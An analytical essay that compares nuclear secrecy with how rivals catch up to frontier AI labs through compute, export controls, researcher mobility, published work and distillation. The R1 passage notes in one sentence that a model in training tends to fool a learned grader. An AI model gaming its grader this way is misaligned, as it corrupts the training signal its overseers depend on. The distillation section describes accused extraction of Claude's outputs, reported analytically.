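States that received a design still had to learn how to build it. Khariton asked for 70 people for the first Soviet weapons laboratory, and officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. American officials said that China later gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that China had already tested. One official compared the design to a cookbook, which does not guarantee a good cake on the first try, and Pakistan reportedly took several years to master part of the design.

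Closed programmes protected tacit knowledge better than they protected documents, because they could control where their people worked. Fuchs handed over papers on a bridge in Santa Fe, but no Soviet engineer could spend years working next to him at Los Alamos. Nobody from the Manhattan Project joined the Soviet bomb programme. Two Soviet spies who had worked on the American project, George Koval and Oscar Seborer, ended up in the Soviet Union, but mistrust limited their usefulness.

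China had a similar experience with Soviet advisers. Chinese scientists remembered the visiting weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, two of the designers left behind shredded documents that the Chinese could still read, but the Chinese could not draw on the designers' experience.

Some evidence also suggests that tacit knowledge was not a very high barrier. The first test by each new nuclear state seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if each had to rediscover a large body of unwritten skill. In their newspaper article, Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly. Britain had more than twenty people with experience at Los Alamos and still took longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. Nearly every state also had to make its own fissile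 material, so the length of its programme does not show how long the design work alone would have taken.

The exception is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in September 1952. It could draw on the national stock of fissile material, and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. But few of them had designed a weapon, and relations between the two laboratories were tense. Livermore's first two bombs failed in the spring of 1953, and the first left its test tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb, in April 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy.

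Livermore had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. It took that long partly because Livermore had chosen not to copy designs that Los Alamos knew would work.

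## Chips that rivals can buy or rent

Livermore did not have to make its own plutonium, because the United States already had a stock of it. AI developers are usually in a similar position with chips. Companies such as Nvidia mass-produce them, and developers can buy them or rent them by the hour. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

A nuclear test destroys its plutonium, but a chip can be reused for many experiments. Chips also suit almost any training technique. Soviet designers had to choose a bomb that suited their plutonium, whereas an AI developer that switches techniques can usually keep its chips. One exception is the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It runs finished models well but is much weaker at training new ones.

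### How cheap a trial can be

Suppose a lab wants to try an idea on a small model with 1 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb gives the number of calculations this takes:

6 × weights × tokens = 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰

The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute, can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, the training would take one chip 83 hours, or eight chips about ten hours. Even at $10 an hour per chip, renting would cost about $830. These figures are invented, but even if the training took several times as long, the lab would have its answer within days.

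At that rate, a cluster of 750 chips could run more than 200 trials a day. In just over two days, the number of trials would match the number of nuclear tests the Soviet Union carried out at Semipalatinsk in 40 years. For its first nuclear test, Britain sent five ships to the other side of the world and used half its plutonium.

However, a nuclear test tried out a complete weapon, while the trial in this example is tiny compared with a full training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, over 30,000 times as many as the trial.

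The richest companies can afford much larger trials. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. One million H100s would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

### When small trials mislead

Some techniques save more compute the larger the model is. Epoch AI gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A lab that tests such a technique only at small scale may wrongly reject it.

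Suppose a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a trial of 10²⁰ calculations, and the factor doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute. A lab could mistake a gain that small for chance, but at 10²⁴ calculations the technique would make training 4.4 times as efficient. A technique can also work on small models and stop helping on large ones.

Labs have to run bigger experiments to find out which techniques keep working at scale. This is one reason most of the compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments rather than the final training of the models they release. The most valuable secret may therefore be which techniques do keep working, since a rival who learns that can skip many expensive trials.

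### What a company's secrets are worth

If a secret technique makes training more efficient, its owner should get better results than other companies from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such advantages in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

Most of the benchmark scores came from a public leaderboard for open-weight models, run by the company Hugging Face. The researchers added closed models from other sources and collected each model's number of training tokens by hand from developers' pages and papers. They calculated training compute with the same rule of thumb as above. For some large closed models, only outside estimates of the size and training data were available.

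They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and corrected the scores for guessing. If *y* is a model's corrected score, written as a fraction, their regression is

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + model

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which avoids predictions above 100 percent. Tenfold more compute adds 0.79, enough to raise a score of 30 percent to about 49 percent. The other terms are:

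- **Period:** progress that all developers share, estimated for one period of twelve months and two of nine.
- **Company:** how much better a developer does than small developers with the same compute in the same period.
- **Model:** whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The researchers converted each effect into the extra compute that would raise scores equally:

compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.79)

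Mertens and colleagues report that developers differ by up to 61-fold in how efficiently they use compute, mainly among smaller models. Microsoft's models, with a company effect of 1.41, scored as well as if they had used about 60 times as much compute. For DeepSeek the factor is only 2.3. Models from the same company also varied a great deal. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

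Company effects explain 14 to 18 percent of the differences in performance in the study's main result, and up to 34 percent in some narrower samples. Compute alone explains 32 percent across all the models and 45 percent among those from major developers.

Company effects matter less at the frontier. The study compared the best model from its first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from its last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It also compared an early model that scored at least 15 percent with the smallest later model from a major developer to reach that threshold. The table shows how much each term contributed to the change in log-odds.

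| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | about 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect of model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change in log-odds | +2.5 | +0.1 |

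At the frontier, the added compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, but GPT-4.5 was an inefficient model by OpenAI's standards. The researchers attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. For the small models, company techniques and shared progress together offset a fiftyfold cut in compute.

These results suggest that secrets matter much less at the frontier than among small models. The gap between OpenAI's and Meta's company effects is equivalent to having about 2.2 times as much compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, and at that pace a company gets 2.2 times as much in about seven months. A rival whose chip supply is growing that fast could make up for OpenAI's advantage without learning its secrets. A rival that can't get more chips would need OpenAI's techniques or equally good ones of its own.

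The seven-month figure is very uncertain. The estimates of company effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI are so imprecise that the effects could be zero, and these are some of the companies whose secrets matter most. Compute was still the main driver at the frontier when the researchers excluded models whose size was known only from outside estimates, but that exclusion also removed important closed models.

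A company effect is also a poor measure of secrecy. It includes the benefits of good data and stronger "teacher" models, as well as secret techniques. It can also miss temporary secrets, because the study gives each company one constant advantage for the whole period. If a company kept a technique to itself for six months before others copied it, much of the benefit would appear under shared progress or the model term.

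The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the researchers had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When the researchers added these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, so the study provides little evidence about the best-known case of a Chinese company catching up.

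### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers how a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute might keep up. Better techniques help only if they benefit that lab more than its rival, because one that doubles both labs' efficiency leaves the gap at tenfold.

A lab with few chips could try to invent better techniques. The shortage encourages its researchers to take risks on ideas that might save a lot of compute. DeepSeek was short of chips when it developed the method it used for R1, which scores each answer against others to the same question. But a richer lab can run more experiments and pay its researchers more. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important techniques, including reasoning models.

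Copying a technique takes fewer resources than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a lab that understood a technique immediately would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, while the leader kept improving. Copying also hasn't removed the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A richer lab can also copy a poorer one, especially if the poorer one publishes its models.

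Distillation favours the follower more clearly, but Epoch guesses that it would shrink a tenfold compute gap only severalfold. Epoch concludes that a lab with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it can't rule this out if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. R1 may be such an exception. Epoch speculatively guesses that o1 used 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, ten times its figure for R1.

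Interconnects gives other reasons why Chinese companies stay close to American ones. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. It can also concentrate on fewer uses, and its main models have not handled images. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by doing much more late-stage training on the model behind GLM-5.2, without repeating the expensive pretraining. American data companies also sell Chinese labs practice tasks for reinforcement learning, possibly the same ones American labs use.

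According to Interconnects, Z.ai is likely to be far more efficient with compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. Mertens and colleagues do not estimate Z.ai separately, and their estimates for other Chinese developers show no clear pattern. The compute factors are about 2 for DeepSeek, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen models and 23 for the start-up 01.AI, compared with 5 for Meta and 6 for Google.

### An attempt to make chips scarce

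Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Like the Combined Development Trust's attempt to buy up the world's uranium ore, the restrictions are meant to lengthen M in the formula for the lag.

The United States has changed its rules on chip exports several times. Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing chips just within the limits, and the government restricted those chips a year later. Nvidia then sold China the H20 until April 2025. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had presumed that it would refuse licences for certain chips, but now it would judge each case separately. One condition, published in the Federal Register, was that shipments of a chip to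 China and Macau could not exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States. According to 80,000 Hours, the Chinese government then told its AI companies to hold off buying one of these chips, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

The trust claimed to control 97 percent of the world's known uranium ore, but the United States has a weaker hold on chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

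Other ways of counting give different ratios. 80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times China's compute, but this figure may count the chips each country's companies control rather than the chips located in each country. Epoch's count leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include them. ChinaTalk counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

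| How Chinese companies get compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

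The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk uses as its world figure. If the rented chips are about 5 percent of the world total, adding them to Epoch's 10 percent lowers the ratio to roughly five to one. This ratio is still too simple, because American companies also use chips in other countries.

ChinaTalk warns that the total may be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The smuggling estimate is especially uncertain, and ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single smuggling case. Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips is higher, at 660,000 through 2025, which it estimates is about a third of China's compute.

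National totals also don't show how unevenly chips are divided among companies. In 2025, OpenAI alone had compute equal to about 60 percent of ChinaTalk's total for all of China.

China can't easily replace foreign chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

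### The rental route and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule prohibited exports to other countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule left unclear whether this covered a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of AI chips.

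In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly the trained model home. ChinaTalk doubts that companies can use chips this far away for large-scale training. But a person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents compute to train its models and prefers foreign providers (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

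On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around its export restrictions by renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives its main terms:

- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if they know it will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of compute.
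- Data centres that work together as one count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between linked sites.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

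The limit is roughly equal to 750 H100s, the size of the cluster in the earlier example. Such a cluster could run hundreds of small trials a day. If it again ran at 40 percent of its maximum speed, it could repeat R1's training in about five months. A training run of the size Epoch guesses for o1 would take more than four years. A Chinese company could therefore still test a new idea quickly on rented chips, but would struggle to use it in a frontier model.

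Export controls could also make American secrets more valuable, because a company that can't get more chips has to find better techniques or copy them.

### Have the controls widened the gap?

Reuters reported in late November that Z.ai had planned to release its next main model, GLM-5.5, that month but was running late. One source said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, but that could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its foreign compute. A source expected its next main model, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

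The new rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was already late, since it had been in force for only about a week when Reuters reported the delay. Existing providers also had almost three more months to get a licence, though some may have cut off Chinese customers early. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American defences against distillation. These accounts are anonymous and cover two companies, and most of the longer delays are forecasts.

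The older controls did not visibly widen the gap either. They began in 2022, and Epoch found that the average lag since 2023 was seven months, while the AI Security Institute measured a shorter lag for open-weight models in 2026 than in 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each new generation of AI. The controls may still have prevented the gap from closing. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that, judging by compute alone, China should be about 13 months behind. Anthropic also argues that Chinese labs lag because they lack compute, but it competes with them and benefits if they get fewer chips.

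Money could explain part of the lag. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in America, about 23 times the $12.4 billion in China, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index (The Next Web, 2026). With so much less to spend, Chinese companies would probably have fewer chips even without the controls. But they have bought over a million graphics cards, chips normally used for gaming and design, to run AI. They would have little reason to do this if they could freely buy better chips, so the controls must have had some effect.

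The gap could also have widened without any new shortage in China if American companies improved faster in 2026 or the tests changed.

Delays over the next year may show which cause matters most. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that defences against distillation should first affect the smaller updates between major models, because these depend on the training that follows pretraining. Limits on rented compute should mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips.

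If the new rule is what slows Chinese companies down, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind than Z.ai and DeepSeek, with the largest effect on their flagship models. So far, the reported delay at Z.ai is weak evidence for another cause, since Z.ai depends less on rented foreign chips than Moonshot does. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks companies already using Chinese chips will have a head start. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

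## Mobile researchers, published work and independent rediscovery

A developer with enough chips still needs to know how to use them. It can read about a technique, hire people who have used it, or work it out independently. Rivals could read about much of the method behind OpenAI's o1 before OpenAI released the model.

### The published precursors of o1

In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford University and Google published a method called STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner"). They had a language model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on those and repeated the cycle. When the model failed a problem, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. As in DeepSeek's later training of R1, nobody had to write out the reasoning by hand. The main difference is that STaR discarded failed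 attempts, while R1's training also steered the model away from them.

OpenAI itself published a related result in May 2023. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues compared two ways of training models to grade mathematical solutions. They found that training on people's judgements of every step (process supervision) worked better than training only on whether the final answer was right (outcome supervision). OpenAI released the 800,000 step judgements it had collected.

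DeepSeek published its own contribution, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in February 2024. The paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that scores each attempt against the others at the same question. The usual method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and compute.

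GRPO brought a modest gain at first, raising a small model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. But seven months before anyone outside OpenAI saw o1, DeepSeek had the algorithm it would use for R1. Three of the main contributors to *DeepSeekMath*, who did the work as interns, also became core contributors to R1.

### From a rumour to a published recipe

On 22 November 2023 The Information reported a technical breakthrough at OpenAI called Q*, which could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before, according to Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project*. Reuters published a similar story, in which two anonymous sources said that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board of a discovery that might threaten humanity (Hetzner 2023, in Fortune).

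These reports are weak evidence of what OpenAI had. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* notes that Reuters had not seen the letter, and that a source told The Verge the board never received such a letter. The mathematics Q* could solve was reportedly simple.

Counting from these reports, Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. Buck is an AI safety researcher who works outside the companies. The actual period of secrecy may have been longer, because the count starts when the project leaked, or shorter, because OpenAI might not have had anything as good as o1 until well into 2024.

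When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and the algorithm from users but disclosed that scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. The full o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, against 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI also published o1-preview's chain of thought on several hard problems. Rivals now knew that the approach worked, roughly what it looked like, and that more compute would improve results.

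On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek (2024) released R1-Lite-Preview and let users read the model's reasoning. DeepSeek claimed the model was as good as o1-preview on AIME and MATH, reporting scores of 52.5 percent on AIME, against 44.6 for o1-preview, and 91.6 percent on MATH, against 85.5. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, it beat o1-preview and several other leading models on three of six reasoning benchmarks. An early user in the forum discussion *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* also found the two about equal at competition mathematics, but thought DeepSeek's model was worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story, so DeepSeek had only partly caught up.

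DeepSeek released the R1 model on 20 January 2025 and published the method within days. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the settings for each stage of training and the number of practice questions of each kind, such as 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in programming. It also explains that DeepSeek avoided using a trained model to grade reasoning problems because the model being trained tends to find ways to fool the grader. A lab with a strong pretrained model and enough compute could now follow the recipe without having to discover these things itself.

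### Hiding the existence of o1 and hiding the method

The length of the lag depends mostly on where the count starts.

| Counting from | To DeepSeek's preview, 20 November 2024 | To R1, 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First press reports of Q*, 22 November 2023 | 364 days | 425 days |
| Release of o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 69 days | 130 days |

OpenAI hid both the capability and the method for the first 295 days, apart from the leak. After that it hid only the method, and DeepSeek caught up in two to four months. If the announcement prompted DeepSeek to start work, hiding the existence of o1 delayed DeepSeek by up to ten months. Hiding the method delayed it by less than four months, since DeepSeek would have needed some of that time for training anyway.

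However, DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning on mathematics in February 2024. If it was going to build a reasoning model anyway, OpenAI gained much less than ten months by staying silent, and perhaps nothing. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the technique. If this hearsay is true, OpenAI underestimated the value of its secret.

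DeepSeek was not entirely independent of OpenAI either. Its researchers acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1* that some web pages in their pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they did not add such answers on purpose. OpenAI was hiding o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek's model is very unlikely to have learned o1's way of reasoning from these pages, but they may still have made it better at mathematics before the reinforcement learning began.

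Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent case, was undisclosed for only six weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. If Chinese models reach its level in March 2027, as scaling01 projects, those six weeks will be about a ninth of the whole lag, compared with 69 to 81 percent for o1. The Mythos figure depends on a forecast, and it is based on matching the model's capability, which a rival could do by a different method.

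Buck and Anders think competition has shortened the time a company can keep its best model to itself. They expect that time to lengthen again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals.

### Why a valuable technique can fit into a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties of training techniques. The first four in the table affect how hard a technique is to protect, and the last two affect how much a thief would want it. The right-hand column applies them to reasoning models.

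| Property | What it means | The method behind reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much someone would have to copy | The idea takes a paragraph, but the software is large |
| Access | How many employees need to know it | Researchers and the engineers who run the training |
| Medium | Where the knowledge exists | Code, documents, conversations and people's memories |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the product | The general idea is easy to notice, the details are not |
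| Transferability | Whether it works on other models and tasks | DeepSeek used it on its own model for mathematics, code and science |
| Shelf life | How long it stays valuable before others find it or something better replaces it | About 14 months from the first reports of Q* to R1 |

Complicated techniques are harder to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between a technique's complexity and its value. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which is simple enough that someone could have given it away in a chat at a party or an overheard phone call.

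Even a single number can be worth knowing. PPO has a setting that controls how far it relies on the second model's predictions, and most public versions set it to 0.95. On a mathematics task, DeepSeek's researchers found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at this value, but nearly as well when they changed it to 1. An engineer who already trains models with PPO could learn this from one sentence and save weeks of experiments.

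This makes people the most likely route for a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts in AI and security, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery and getting people to talk, as the biggest threat. The experts also worried that employees would give secrets away by accident in conversation or conference talks.

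The experts thought that even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could plausibly learn something from a former employee. Their ratings are judgements about what is feasible, and nobody knows how often such leaks happen. Stopping a determined state would take measures far beyond what companies normally do.

### Researchers who change jobs

Soviet engineers could not hire anyone from the Manhattan Project, but AI researchers often change employers, and California law makes this easy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there, and since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. A researcher in California can therefore move straight from one company to its rival.

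Companies have competed hard for these people. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a group of leading researchers for a new laboratory, several of them from OpenAI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up they had helped found after leaving OpenAI.

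Trapit Bansal, one of Meta's recruits, had helped create o1. He moved in June 2025, five months after DeepSeek published its method, so Meta didn't need him for the basic idea. It was presumably paying for what a paper leaves out, such as experience of running this kind of training and a sense of what to try next. A commenter on Buck and Anders' essay similarly argues that someone who could read everything inside a lab would still learn less than someone who runs experiments there.

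Chinese researchers also change employers. The author list of *DeepSeek-R1* marks five contributors as having left the team, none of them among the 18 core contributors. One of the five, Luo Fuli, later joined the electronics company Xiaomi to work on its language models.

Buck estimates that having an AI company's private information would be about as useful to him as knowing now everything that will be semi-public, including rumours, in two and a half months. The company employees he asked gave similar answers. However, he was thinking of information that helps with AI safety, and he already hears a lot of gossip, so the figure could be quite different for a competitor hiring an insider to help build a model. He considers secret algorithms the least important part of what insiders know.

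Another commenter disagrees, believing that companies have kept many trade secrets from the public, though far more information passes between the companies. If so, a technique might spread among the leading American companies within months but take much longer to reach a university or a company in China. The commenter can't explain why, in that case, open-weight models are only a few months behind. The secrets may matter less than insiders think, or the makers of open-weight models may catch up by distillation, without learning the secrets.

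### Lawful know-how and stolen secrets

Employees may take their general skills and knowledge of the field to a new job, but not trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to protect. Copying secret files is illegal, and so is passing on a trade secret from memory. But a company may use a rival's secret technique if it discovers the technique independently or works it out by studying a product it obtained lawfully.

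In practice, nobody can draw this line exactly. A researcher who spent a year on an approach that failed will not try it again at the next company, and may never mention why. California's courts do not let an employer block a job move just because the employee would inevitably use what they know.

Prosecutors have an easier case when someone copies files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files mostly described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, so they would have helped a rival build and run computing systems more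 than train a better model on the systems it had.

It is harder to show that a competitor benefited. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal, or that the employees used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI.

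Trade-secret law gives companies some protection against employees who copy documents, because copying leaves a record, but much less against employees who join a rival and explain an idea at a whiteboard.

### How soon someone else finds the idea

Suppose nobody leaks a technique, and rivals have to find it for themselves. If one team would need *T* years on average, and its chance of success is the same every month, the probability that it still hasn't found the technique after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*). If *n* teams search independently, the probability that none of them has found it is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, or e^(−*nt*/*T*). The average wait for the first success is then

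average wait = *T* / *n*

A technique that would take one team eight years to find would take ten teams 0.8 years on average, or just under ten months. There is a 37 percent chance that all ten are still searching after that time, and an 8 percent chance after two years.

How long it takes to find an idea depends as much on how many people are looking for it as on how difficult it is. France took so long to find the key idea for its hydrogen bomb partly because only about twenty people were working on it. A leading AI company's competitors have many more people looking for ways to improve the same kind of model.

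The formula assumes that each month brings the same chance of success, but research often involves a series of steps that every team has to complete. Suppose each of the ten teams needs between seven and nine years, with every length in between equally likely. The average is still eight years, but the first team to finish would take 7.2 years on average, instead of ten months. Adding teams therefore helps much less when success depends on steady work than when it depends on a lucky idea.

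The teams must also be independent, but AI researchers read the same papers, so they may all try the same approach and all miss the right one. If ten teams are pursuing only three approaches, and the teams with the same approach succeed or fail together, *n* is 3 and the average wait rises to 2.7 years. Shared papers also shorten the wait by making each team faster. STaR and GRPO presumably reduced *T* for everyone who read about them.

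It is hard for an outsider even to tell whether two discoveries were independent. In March 2022 Google's DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" finding, that developers should use smaller models and more training data for a given amount of compute. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this. The three companies may have found it independently within a short time. But former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic a year earlier, so they may have brought the idea, or part of it, with them.

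The reasoning models of 2024 give a rough test of these assumptions. No rival released one in the 295 days between the first reports of Q* and o1-preview. Then DeepSeek released its preview on 20 November, Alibaba followed on 28 November and Google on 19 December. Suppose that three independent releases were equally likely to fall on any of the 405 days from the first reports of Q* to the end of 2024. The chance that all three would fall in the 110 days after o1-preview is

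(110 / 405)³ ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent. The calculation is crude, since it picks the dates after the fact and treats a release as if it were a discovery. Pretrained models also got better during 2024, which made success more likely towards the end of the year whatever OpenAI did. Even so, the timing suggests that the announcement of o1 led rivals to start work, to hurry, or to release what they already had. Hiding the existence of o1 therefore probably bought OpenAI more time than hiding how it worked.

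## What selling access to a model gives away

OpenAI itself ended the secrecy around o1, because it could not sell the model without showing it to people. The American government did not need to earn money from its atomic bombs, so it never had to give the Soviet Union access to them. AI companies earn much of their money by selling their models' answers to strangers, some of whom may work for a rival. A rival that collects enough answers can train its own model on them.

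### How distillation works

DeepSeek distilled R1 in three steps, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

1. The developer puts a large set of questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and collects its answers.
2. The developer throws away the wrong answers.
3. The developer trains another model, the "student", on the answers that remain.

In the last step, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. If the student gives a probability *p* to the token that the teacher actually wrote, its error on that token is

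error = −ln(*p*)

The error is 2.3 when *p* is 10 percent and 0.7 when *p* is 50 percent. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

A student model that imitates a teacher's output gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it would get feedback only on each whole attempt, and it would first have to produce some good attempts. With the method DeepSeek used for R1, a model that fails all 16 attempts at a question learns nothing from that question, because every score equals the average. It could still learn something by imitating a teacher's solution.

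A distilled student can solve more problems, and it may pick up the teacher's way of reasoning. But its developer does not get the teacher's weights or learn from the answers how the teacher was trained. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told American senators in April that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot be used to steal a whole model (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Distillation therefore shortens the capability lag much more than the technique lag.

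Access to a model can help a rival in other ways. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers, and DeepSeek could use those grades for reinforcement learning. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of using Claude to help build its training environments and study new model designs. This kind of help could speed up a rival's search for its own techniques, even though Claude's answers do not reveal Anthropic's.

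### How much a student can learn

In October 2026 Hindustan Times reported that a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The article credits a study published in July but names neither the small model nor the test. The 45.8 percent matches none of the scores Epoch AI lists for four of DeepSeek's distilled models, so it is unclear what was being compared.

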